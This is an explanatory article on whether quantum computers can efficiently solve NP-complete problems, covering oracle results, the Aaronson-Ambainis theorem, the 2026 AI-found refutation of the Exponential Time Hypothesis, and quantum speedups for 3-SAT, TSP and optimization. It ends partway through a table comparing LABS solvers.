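Problems in NP ask whether there is an x that passes some efficient check. A harder kind of problem asks whether there is an x such that every y passes. For example, one such problem asks whether there is a circuit with at most 100 gates that gives the same output as a given larger circuit on every input. Adding more layers of "there is" and "for every" gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. If P equaled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, because an efficient method for one layer could remove the layers one at a time, starting from the innermost. Most complexity theorists expect the hierarchy to be infinite, with new problems at every level.

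Researchers long did not know whether the hierarchy contains all of BQP, even relative to an oracle. Aaronson proposed a problem called Forrelation as a possible counterexample. The input is a pair of black-box functions, f and g, that assign +1 or −1 to every n-bit string. The task is to tell whether the two functions are random and unrelated or g is correlated with the Fourier transform of f. The Fourier transform of f at a string y is the sum of f(x) over all strings x, with the sign of f(x) reversed when x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions.

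Suppose n is 2 and f is +1 on 00, 01 and 10 and −1 on 11. At 00 the transform is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. It is also 2 at 01 and 10, and at 11 it is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2. A function g with the same values as f therefore matches the transform's sign on every string.

A quantum computer can detect the match with the sign flips and Hadamard gates that Grover's algorithm uses. It starts from the equal superposition, and a query to f multiplies each amplitude by f's value. Hadamard gates then turn the amplitudes into the Fourier transform of f, up to scale, and a query to g multiplies them by g's values. In the example, all four amplitudes are now +1/2, so a final set of Hadamard gates produces 00 with certainty. If f and g are unrelated, the signs are a random mixture, and the all-zeros string has probability about 1/2^n. Aaronson found a version that needs a single query. A classical algorithm, even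 a randomized one, needs at least about 2^(n/2)/n queries.

In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved that no algorithm in the polynomial hierarchy can do this task with more than an exponentially small advantage over guessing. They used a variant with a weaker correlation, for which a quantum computer needs about n queries. BQP is therefore not inside the hierarchy relative to a suitable oracle. *IQP circuits for 2-Forrelation* (2026) extended the result to IQP circuits, a restricted type of quantum circuit in which gate order doesn't matter.

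Quantum computers can solve Forrelation, which is outside the polynomial hierarchy, but this does not imply that they can solve NP-complete problems. Nobody has shown how to translate 3-SAT into Forrelation, so solving Forrelation does not help with 3-SAT. In the black-box setting, BQP and NP each contain problems that the other lacks.

### What would follow if BQP contained NP

If efficient randomized classical algorithms could solve NP-complete problems, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, as it would if P equaled NP. Anyone who believes the hierarchy is infinite therefore has a reason to doubt that randomness makes NP-complete problems easy. Nobody has proved that the hierarchy would also collapse if quantum computers could solve these problems efficiently.

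Aaronson and colleagues trace the difference to where the randomness comes from. A coin-tossing algorithm is an ordinary algorithm with an extra input, the list of tosses. In a proof, one can fix that list in advance or estimate the fraction of possible lists that lead to a "yes". A quantum algorithm has no such list, because its randomness appears only at the end, when measurement turns squared amplitudes into probabilities.

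They then built an oracle relative to which BQP contains NP and the hierarchy is still infinite. They started with a random oracle, because earlier work had shown that the hierarchy is infinite relative to one. To this they added the answers to every problem in P^#P, a class that contains NP and also covers counting the solutions to an NP problem. They encoded each "yes" as a Forrelated pair of functions and each "no" as an unrelated pair. A quantum computer can decode any answer quickly. By Raz and Tal's theorem, algorithms in the hierarchy can barely distinguish the encoded answers from random bits, which do not help them, so the levels of the hierarchy stay separate.

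| Oracle | Does P equal NP? | Does BQP contain NP? | Polynomial hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a PSPACE-complete problem | Yes | Yes | Collapses to P |
| Random | No | No | Infinite |
| Random, with answers in Forrelation code | No | Yes | Infinite |

The table has no row in which P = NP and BQP does not contain NP. If BQP does not contain NP, then P ≠ NP, both in the real world and in every oracle world. The last row shows that the converse fails in at least one oracle world. A proof that P ≠ NP implies that BQP does not contain NP would therefore have to be nonrelativizing, as would a proof that the polynomial hierarchy collapses if BQP contains NP.

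The coded oracle is artificial and gives no reason to think that real 3-SAT formulas contain messages that only quantum computers can read. But it helps explain why, as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, there is "no structural evidence" linking the belief that NP lies outside BQP to anything that complexity theorists believed before quantum computing. Nobody even knows how to show that P would equal NP if BQP contained NP. The belief rests instead on the black-box bound and on the lack of any promising way around it.

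### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Bennett and colleagues' theorem covers one kind of task, finding a marked item. In the late 2000s Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked more broadly whether there is any yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits that a quantum computer can answer with exponentially fewer queries than a classical computer.

In November 2026 the answer turned out to be no. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean checked it. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) soon gave a second proof.

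The theorem is about polynomials. Each query multiplies an amplitude by a factor that depends on one bit of the string, so after T queries the amplitudes involve products of at most T bits. Squaring them to get a probability doubles that maximum. The probability that the quantum computer answers yes is therefore a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits, and its value always lies between 0 and 1.

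The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. Physical Superintelligence illustrates this with a polynomial in four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04/2 = 0.02, and the same goes for x₂.

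Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that a polynomial of this kind must have at least one fairly influential bit if its value varies noticeably from string to string. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, shows that if the degree is at most d and the variance is at least ε, some bit has an influence of at least (ε/d)^7. This bound does not depend on the length of the string. The variance condition is necessary because the average of a million bits has degree 1 but no influential bit, and its variance is tiny since it is nearly always very close to 1/2. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had proved a bound that shrinks exponentially as d grows, which is too weak to rule out an exponential quantum advantage.

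A classical computer can use influential bits to simulate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes the value into the polynomial, and repeats this with the polynomial that remains. In the example, if x₄ is 1, the remaining polynomial is 0.6 + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, which lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The classical computer stops once the variance is small. The polynomial is then close to its average on most strings, so for those strings the average is a good estimate of the quantum computer's probability of answering yes.

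The influences limit how many bits the computer has to read. For a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1, they add up to at most d, and reading a bit lowers their total, on average, by that bit's influence. In the example, the total starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.05 once the computer has read x₄. If every read lowers the total by at least (ε/d)^7, the process stops after at most d^8/ε^7 reads on average. For a fixed ε, this bound grows as a fixed power of the number of quantum queries, so the quantum advantage can be polynomial but not exponential.

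This result supports the usual argument's premise that large quantum speedups need structure, but it does not show that NP-complete problems lack the right structure. It also counts only reads of the input, which Swayne (2026) distinguishes from total computing time in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The difference is decisive for 3-SAT because a classical computer can read an entire formula in polynomial time, and the hard part is working out whether the formula has a solution.

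The theorem also does not rule out the best-known quantum speedups. Shor's algorithm depends on a hidden period, which a random function almost never has, and simulations of physics and chemistry generally do not use an oracle. After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson (2026) replied in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof excludes only a type of speedup that he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

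Quantum computers can achieve exponential speedups even on random oracles if the task is to find something instead of answering yes or no. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry described such a search problem, whose solutions are easy to check. A random oracle marks some symbols as allowed, and the goal is to find a word of a particular, highly structured error-correcting code that uses only allowed symbols. A quantum computer can do this with exponentially fewer queries than a classical one. The result does not provide a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, and Bennett and colleagues' bound for NP holds relative to random oracles too.

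Uniformly random bits are also a special case. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) had already shown that the versions of the conjecture for several other natural distributions are equivalent. But NP-hardness is about the worst case, and a theorem about most strings doesn't cover the exceptional ones.

### A claimed proof that NP-hard problems are not in BQP

A proof that a particular problem in NP requires black-box search would close the gap in the usual argument. Czerwinski (2023), in *NP-hard problems are not in BQP*, claims to have proved this, and P ≠ NP in the process.

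The problem is to decide, given a program M, a number n and a time limit t, whether M accepts any n-bit input within t steps. It is NP-complete. An accepted input serves as proof of a yes answer, and a checker can verify it by running M on that input for t steps. Without the time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. A program that has not accepted yet may still accept later, and in general there is no way to tell. Czerwinski tries to use this undecidability to show that the time-limited version is hard.

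He first claims that for some program M, finding an accepted input requires black-box search. For any given n, a large enough time limit t doesn't change which inputs M accepts, so he concludes that the time-limited version also requires black-box search. But the necessary t can grow faster than any computable function of n, which invalidates the result. The problem's input includes t written as t ones, so an algorithm counts as efficient if its number of steps is polynomial in t. Once t is larger than 2^n, running M for t steps on each of the 2^n possible inputs takes less than about t² steps, so exhaustive search is efficient.

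Czerwinski recognizes that he also needs a bound for small t, but the proof fails there. He argues that an algorithm faster than black-box search could decide whether "such an x" exists, which is undecidable, so there can be no such algorithm. "Such an x" can be read in two ways, and neither produces a contradiction. If x is an input that M accepts within t steps, its existence is decidable, because a computer can run M for t steps on every n-bit string, which takes exponential time but always gives the answer. Chavrimootoo (2024) made this point about an earlier version in *A Brief Note on a Recent Claim About NP-Hard Problems and BQP*. If x is an input that M accepts only after more than t steps, the question is undecidable, but an algorithm that looks only at the first t steps would not answer it.

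Another error in the argument is treating slow as impossible. An undecidable problem has no algorithm at any speed, so the inference, if valid, would rule out even exhaustive search.

In his October 2024 revision, Czerwinski thanks Chavrimootoo for finding problems in the previous version but keeps this step. *On Czerwinski's "P ≠ NP relative to a P-complete oracle"* (2023) found a related flaw in his earlier paper on P and NP, which confused the number of queries an algorithm makes with the time it takes. Neither of Czerwinski's papers explains why a program that can inspect M's code would gain nothing from doing so, so both again rely on the unproved premise about structure.

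### VP ≠ VNP and the distance to P ≠ NP

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 do not settle whether BQP contains NP either. They concern two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas add up one product for every way of choosing entries so that each row and each column contributes exactly one, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign.

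The signs make the determinant easy to compute, and a standard method from linear algebra does so in polynomial time. The permanent is at least as hard to compute as the number of solutions to any NP problem. VP consists of families of polynomials, such as the determinant, that have small circuits made only of additions and multiplications (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). VNP also includes sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is one of its hardest members.

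Anthropic's paper proves that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c above zero. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's bound has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, and that the best known circuits use about 2^n operations. Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it grows only slightly faster than those powers do. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound for n = 1,000 would be about 3 million, compared with a billion for n^3. It would not overtake n^3 until n passed 134 million.

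A bound on the size of algebraic circuits does not imply P ≠ NP, because an ordinary computer can do more than add and multiply. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) points out that these circuits have to produce the correct formula for all numbers, while an ordinary computer works with zeros and ones and can manipulate them in any way, which gives it many more possible shortcuts. The bound does not limit BQP either. Quantum computers are even further from algebraic circuits, since their gates do not add and multiply the input numbers.

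Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP will come. Lance Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026). Such a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach. A reader replied that people could once have said this about the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, whose proof had to rule out every possible arrangement.

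Aaronson had become much more optimistic a week earlier, after OpenAI proved a lower bound on the time needed to multiply matrices (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The result is a good reason to take his forecast seriously, since the bound also rules out every algorithm of a certain kind. But multiplying matrices, like computing the permanent, is an algebraic problem, and the same methods may not work for programs that manipulate bits freely.

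A proof of P ≠ NP would also leave open whether BQP contains NP if the proof relied on a property that classical programs have but quantum programs lack, such as the ability to separate an algorithm from its random choices.

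## How fast classical algorithms can solve 3-SAT

Classical algorithms for 3-SAT have been much faster than black-box search for decades because they can use the formula's conditions. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the early example of Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer's 1985 branching algorithm, which takes about 1.618^n steps for n variables, compared with 2^n for exhaustive search.

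### Schöning's random walk

Uwe Schöning found a faster and simpler method in 1999. It starts from a random assignment. If the assignment fails, the algorithm picks a condition that doesn't hold and flips one of its three variables at random. It repeats this up to 3n times. If it still has no solution, it starts again from a new random assignment.

These flips are better than blind guesses because a failing condition always contains at least one variable with the wrong value. The only solution to the seven-condition formula is 101. At 001, the failing condition is (x or y or not z) and only x is wrong, so the flip moves towards the solution with probability 1/3 and away from it with probability 2/3. At 000, both x and z are wrong, so the probability of moving towards the solution rises to 2/3. For any 3-SAT formula that has a solution, this probability is at least 1/3.

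A walk with those odds has only about a 1/2^j chance of ever correcting j wrong variables, so each wrong variable cuts the chance of success by about half. In a random starting assignment, each variable is wrong with probability 1/2, so the average factor per variable is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A single walk therefore succeeds with probability of about (3/4)^n, and about (4/3)^n walks are enough.

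Grover's algorithm can speed up this random walk, as Andris Ambainis pointed out in the early 2000s. Each candidate is a starting assignment and a list of random choices, and checking a candidate means running the walk. A fraction of about (3/4)^n of the candidates succeed, so the quantum search takes about the square root of (4/3)^n rounds, or 1.155^n. The table leaves out constant factors and the time each step takes.

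| Method | Growth | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2^n | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618^n | 7.9 × 10^20 | 6.3 × 10^41 |
| Grover search over assignments | 1.414^n | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Schöning's walk | 1.333^n | 3.1 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Schöning's walk with Grover | 1.155^n | 1.8 × 10^6 | 3.1 × 10^12 |

A plain Grover search has therefore been slower than the best classical method for 3-SAT since 1999. A quantum computer became faster again only by speeding up the classical method. Later classical algorithms lowered the base from 1.333 to about 1.307, which was roughly the best known at the start of 2026.

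### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its stronger forms

Classical running times for 3-SAT fell from 2^n to 2^(0.69n), then to 2^(0.42n) and 2^(0.39n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which implies that the running time cannot fall below 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero.

In k-SAT, each condition may contain up to k variables. Schöning's walk gets slower as k grows, because a failing condition may contain only one wrong variable among k. Its running time is about (2 − 2/k)^n, which is 1.8^n for k = 10 and 1.98^n for k = 100. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm's running time approaches 2^n in this way as k grows. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

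Grover's algorithm halves the exponent of Schöning's walk for every condition length k. Around 2020, researchers proposed quantum versions of the strong exponential time hypothesis, under which the best quantum running time approaches 2^(n/2) as conditions get longer. If these had been right, Grover's algorithm would have been essentially optimal even when the computer can read the formula.

Nobody had proved any of these conjectures, and a proof of any one of them would also have proved P ≠ NP. Researchers still relied on them widely. More than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger conjecture, according to an Anthropic count reported in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

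### The refutation of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved ETH (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. OpenAI's model found an algorithm the same day.

Both algorithms are classical and deterministic, meaning they make no random choices, and both count the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of both as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) for any fixed k, where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. As n grows, the exponent becomes a shrinking fraction of n, written o(n), so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. This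 refutes the strong hypothesis too. Its quantum counterpart for fixed k is also false, because a quantum computer can run any classical algorithm.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, there would be no saving with 65,536 variables, since log n is 16, log log n is 4, and the fraction is 4/√16 = 1. The exponent would fall to n/2, the same as for a plain Grover search, at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. Matching the quantum version of Schöning's walk would take roughly 2^3100 variables.

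The proof assistant Lean has checked both refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. This running time is still subexponential, and Szeider read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a separate, elementary proof in 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively.

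Impagliazzo and Paturi are also examining the refutation of their own hypothesis. OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought them in, and the three opened the examination to the research community. As of November 28, according to Novaknown, they had issued no report and set no date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of the year and were asking colleagues what form it should take.

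### How the algorithm counts without trying every assignment

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes the problem at the center of Anthropic's method. There are K nodes, and every pair shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that gives a number for every setting of the strings it shares. The task is to multiply the K numbers for each setting of all the strings, then add up the products.

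A formula fits this pattern if each node stands for a group of conditions and the strings hold the values of the variables that two groups share. A table entry is 1 if the group's conditions hold for those values and 0 otherwise. A product is 1 only when every group's conditions hold, so the sum is the number of solutions.

With three nodes, the tables are A(x, y), B(y, z) and C(z, x), and x, y and z are now strings with N possible values each. Trying every combination takes N³ steps. But adding up A(x, y) × B(y, z) over all y is matrix multiplication, which Volker Strassen showed in 1969 can be done in about N^2.81 steps for N × N matrices. One more pass over the result, using C, gives the exact count.

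With many nodes, the cost depends on the order in which the computer combines the tables, and no single order is cheap enough. Anthropic's algorithm gets around this by loosening the links between nodes. It gives each of the two nodes its own copy of a shared bit, a and b, and adds a test that equals 1 if the copies agree and 0 if they differ. For one bit, the test can be written as

(1 + (−1)^a × (−1)^b) / 2

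The formula gives 1 if a and b agree, because the two signs multiply to +1, and 0 if they differ. In each of the two terms, a and b now appear in separate factors, so the nodes are no longer connected.

Cutting every link this way would double the number of terms for each shared bit and save no computation. Anthropic's algorithm uses more elaborate identities that handle many tests together. These identities also turn the tests into an exact sum of terms with plus and minus signs, and each term can be computed efficiently in its own order. Within each term, the algorithm merges groups of nodes and then applies the same procedure to the smaller network that remains.

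The square root in the running time comes from this recursion. Each level squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Starting from two nodes, t levels give K = 2^(2^t) nodes and multiply the exponent by about (1/√2)^t, which equals 1/√(log K) because 2^t = log K.

The method's running time depends on the number of conditions, which can be far larger than the number of variables. A preliminary step called sparsification therefore splits the formula into many formulas with fewer conditions each, which adds the factor of log log n. OpenAI's proof uses a different method after sparsification. Cook lists the techniques in a simplified version by Shiva Kintali, which include a limit on how often each variable occurs and rational interpolation, which reconstructs a ratio of two polynomials from its values at a set of points.

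### The sizes at which the new algorithms win

Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions to be satisfied) applies to a version of OpenAI's algorithm that appears in an appendix and attains the stated running time. The version in the main text remains an exhaustive search up to at least 2^(10^10) variables. Both numbers far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 2^266.

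According to Majdoddin, Anthropic's paper includes its own threshold: the number of conditions must exceed 2^8000 for the paper's bound to beat trying every assignment. Majdoddin set a harder test by comparing the algorithm with the best earlier ones, then improved the algorithm to lower the thresholds.

| Input | Anthropic's algorithm wins from about | After Majdoddin's improvements |
|---|---|---|
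| As many conditions as variables | 2^33858 conditions | 2^420 conditions |
| Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

All of these algorithms are what computer scientists call galactic, meaning they are faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur. A usable algorithm would need a different idea, because better engineering of the same one is unlikely to help enough. Halving a factor of 1/√(log K) requires a log K four times as large, which raises K to its fourth power. Majdoddin also proves, in a model that counts only the main term of the running time, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's recursion can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

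At any size a computer can store, the ranking in the table for 100 and 200 variables is unchanged. The quantum version of Schöning's walk still needs the fewest steps, though each of its rounds runs a whole walk on error-corrected qubits and is far slower than a classical step. For large enough n, the new classical algorithms beat both that walk and a plain Grover search. It is also not obvious how Grover's algorithm could speed them up, because they add up signed numbers rather than search a list of candidates.

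### Where Grover's speedup survives

The new algorithms help with other problems only if the translation into 3-SAT adds few variables. For a circuit, every gate adds one. If an OR gate has inputs x and y, the new variable z stands for its output, and three conditions force it to have the right value:

(not x or z) and (not y or z) and (x or y or not z)

For a circuit with n inputs and s gates, the number of conditions is proportional to s, so Anthropic's bound gives a running time of about 2^(s/√log s), leaving out the constant in the exponent. This beats the 2^(n/2) of Grover's algorithm only if s grows more slowly than n√log n, which is about 3,200 gates for 1,000 inputs. On much larger circuits, Grover's algorithm keeps its quadratic speedup.

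*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the refutation to nondeterministic machines, idealized computers that guess bits as they run and accept if some series of guesses works. An ordinary computer can simulate T steps of such a machine with the same saving in the exponent as for 3-SAT. But T includes the steps that check the guesses as well as those that make them, so if a machine guesses n bits and spends n² steps checking them, the simulation takes far longer than trying all 2^n guesses.

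The refutations also leave open the case of formulas whose conditions may be of any length. Brunner and colleagues note that there may still be no algorithm that solves these substantially faster than 2^n. The new algorithms need a fixed k, and splitting long conditions into short ones adds too many variables when a formula has many long conditions. The corresponding quantum conjecture, with 2^(n/2) in place of 2^n, has not been refuted either.

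The 3-SAT speedup extends to some well-known NP-hard problems but not others. *Independent Set*, which asks for a large group of points in a network with no two directly linked, now has a subexponential algorithm. Computational Complexity points out that the traveling salesman problem and Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target, gain nothing because their translations into 3-SAT create too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle in problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. A natural way to express connectedness takes about n log n variables. Dividing that by √log n leaves an exponent of n√log n, which is larger than the exponent of n for exhaustive search.

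### How far this is from polynomial time

For a formula with m = 1,000,000 conditions, dividing the exponent by √log m would reduce it from 1,000,000 to about 224,000, if the constant were 1. A running time of m³ corresponds to an exponent of about 60, so the new algorithms are much closer to exhaustive search than to an efficient method.

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had already proposed a weaker conjecture in 1990, that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. This would rule out a running time of 2^(L^0.99), for example. The 2026 algorithms don't contradict the conjecture, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with L replaced by the number of variables. They also show that many of the lower bounds based on ETH still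 hold under the weaker conjecture, with only a slightly smaller exponent. Subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require a much faster method for 3-SAT, with a running time of 2^(n^(o(1))), and even that could be slower than polynomial.

### What the refutation does to the oracle argument

ETH was in effect the conjecture that an algorithm that reads a 3-SAT formula can reduce the exponent of a black-box search by only a constant factor. The two new classical algorithms reduce it by more than that. A quantum computer could also run either algorithm and, for large enough n, would need far fewer steps than the 2^(n/2) of Bennett and colleagues' black-box bound.

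The new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, so NP may still lie outside BQP. The evidence that it does consists largely of failed attempts to find structure that a fast algorithm could use. That evidence is weaker than it seemed, because two AI models found within a day of each other what specialists had missed for 27 years. The failure to find an efficient quantum algorithm for 3-SAT is weaker evidence still, because fewer people have looked for one.

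## Smaller exponents for NP-hard optimization, and what they cost

Quantum algorithms can also use the structure of an NP-hard problem. Most that do so apply Grover's search to part of a good classical algorithm, as Ambainis did with Schöning's random walk. Their running times are often far below the 2^(n/2) of a plain Grover search, but they are still exponential, and the speedup over the underlying classical algorithm is at most quadratic. A few newer algorithms may give larger speedups. That would matter in practice because error-corrected quantum computers will be so slow that an algorithm with a quadratic speedup may have to run for years before it beats its classical counterpart.

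### Backtracking

Many of the best SAT solvers, which are programs for problems like 3-SAT, build on backtracking. This method sets one variable at a time and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it leads to a contradiction. In the seven-condition formula, setting x and y to false leaves one condition that requires z to be true and another that requires it to be false, so the solver abandons that setting. Two of the other three settings of x and y fail in the same way. The remaining one, x true and y false, forces z to be true, which gives the solution 101.

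The partial assignments form a tree, with the empty assignment at the root and longer ones further down. This search visits 8 of the full tree's 15 nodes. On large formulas it can visit far fewer nodes than the full tree contains, but in the worst case the number it visits still grows exponentially.

Grover's algorithm can't search such a tree directly, because it needs a numbered list of candidates and the shape of the tree only becomes clear during the search. Montanaro (2015), in *Quantum walk speedup of backtracking algorithms*, instead used a quantum walk, in which amplitude spreads from node to node. The walk starts at the root. Each step mixes the amplitude of every node at an even depth with that of its children, then does the same at odd depths, skipping any node that holds a solution. If the tree contains a solution, a sizable part of the starting state stays fixed throughout the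 walk, and otherwise almost none of it does. Phase estimation, a standard routine, detects the difference in about √(Tn) steps, where T is the number of nodes and n is the depth of the tree.

To find the solution, the algorithm repeats this test on smaller and smaller subtrees, for a total of about √T × n^(3/2) × log n steps. The method works with any rule for choosing the next variable, so improvements to the classical solver carry over to the quantum one. However, T is the number of nodes in the whole tree, and a lucky classical search can stop long before searching all of it. *Improved quantum backtracking algorithms using effective resistance estimates* (2017) describes a later version whose running time depends on the number of nodes the classical search visits.

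Averages can make the speedup look larger than it is. If trees with T = 2^k nodes occur with probability proportional to 2^(−k/2), for k from 0 to n, the average of T grows as 2^(n/2), while the average of √T grows only in proportion to n. Montanaro notes that a suitable mix of inputs can produce this exponential gap between the averages even though the speedup on each input is about quadratic.

Senge (2026) applies the method to several network problems in *Polynomial-Space Quantum Algorithms from Classical Branching*. One is to color n points with four colors so that no two linked points match. A classical backtracking search takes about 1.6981^n steps and the quantum version about 1.3032^n. For 100 points, that is about 10^23 steps compared with 3 × 10^11.

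### The traveling salesman problem

The fastest known classical algorithm for the general traveling salesman problem dates from 1962. It finds the shortest path through every set of cities, starting with small sets and adding one city at a time. With n cities there are 2^n sets, so it takes about 2^n steps, far fewer than trying every order would take. The algorithm stores its results in a table where each entry depends on earlier ones, which makes it hard to speed up with a quantum computer.

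In *Quantum Speedups for Exponential-Time Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, Ambainis, Balodis and colleagues (2018) divided the work between a classical and a quantum computer. The classical computer fills in the table only for sets of up to about a quarter of the cities. The quantum computer then searches for the best way to split the tour into halves and each half into quarters, looking up the quarters in the table.

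With 20 cities, the full table covers about a million sets, but only 21,700 of them have five cities or fewer. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten cities in one half of the tour and 252 ways to split a half into quarters. Ignoring small factors, the quantum search takes roughly the square root of the product of these two numbers, or about 6,800 rounds. For a large number of cities, n, the smaller table takes about 1.755^n steps and the search about 1.682^n. Making the stored pieces slightly smaller than a quarter balances the two at about 1.728^n steps each.

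That remained the record until *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (Miyamoto, 2026) lowered it to 1.70961^n. The new algorithm cuts the tour into four paths of unequal length. For the longest path, it randomly colors the cities red and blue and stores only the sets with certain numbers of each color. A given coloring usually misses the best tour, but a Grover-style search makes up for this in less time than storing the full table would take.

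Both algorithms need quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which a quantum computer could read at many addresses in superposition. Miyamoto's algorithm stores about 1.70961^n words, or 2 × 10^23 for 100 cities, and nobody has built a QRAM of any useful size. Classical algorithms are also faster than 2^n in some special cases. If every road has the same length and runs in both directions, the problem is to find any round trip that visits each city once. A classical algorithm does this without QRAM in about 1.657^n steps, fewer than the general quantum algorithm needs.

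### Choosing what to search

A quadratic speedup can also disappear if the quantum computer searches too large a set of candidates. *Harnessing problem structure for end-to-end quantum speed-ups* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the problem of deciding which warehouses to open and which one should serve each customer.

With four possible warehouses and three customers, the usual encoding has one bit per warehouse and one per warehouse-customer pair. That makes 16 bits and 65,536 candidates, so Grover's search needs roughly 256 rounds. A classical computer only has to try the 16 sets of open warehouses, since each customer then goes to the cheapest open one. The quantum computer regains its advantage if it searches those sets too. Only 14 are worth considering, because at least one warehouse has to be open and three customers never need more than three warehouses, so the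 search takes about four rounds.

With a warehouses, the better search takes about 2^(a/2) steps, compared with 2^a classically. Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact, deterministic classical algorithm can be substantially faster than 2^a if satisfiability with conditions of any length takes close to 2^n steps for n variables. The 2026 algorithms leave that conjecture open. This quadratic speedup therefore has better support than most.

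### QAOA on low-autocorrelation sequences

The quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA) begins with an equal superposition of all strings and alternates two operations, rather than building on a classical method. One operation rotates each string's complex amplitude by an angle proportional to the string's cost. The other mixes the amplitudes of strings that differ in one bit. With well-chosen settings, interference moves amplitude towards low-cost strings. QAOA is a heuristic with no general performance guarantee, so researchers run it on small inputs and extrapolate.

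The most cited results concern low-autocorrelation binary sequences (LABS), which have uses in radar and communications. The task is to find a sequence of N plus and minus ones that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. To measure the resemblance, one multiplies the overlapping entries at each shift, adds the products, squares the sum, and then adds the squares for all shifts. The total is 3² + 2² + 1² = 14 for + + + + and 1² + 0² + (−1)² = 2 for + + + −.

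*Evidence of Scaling Advantage for the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2023) fitted how QAOA's running time grows on LABS. According to *Prioritizing Search Space Regions in the Low Autocorrelation Binary Sequences Problem* (2026), the data came from noiseless simulations of up to 40 qubits. The classical figures below are also fits, from *New Improvements in Solving Large LABS Instances* (2025).

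| Method | Fitted growth | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound (classical, proves the optimum) | 1.73^N | 6 × 10^23 |
| QAOA alone | 1.46^N | 3 × 10^16 |
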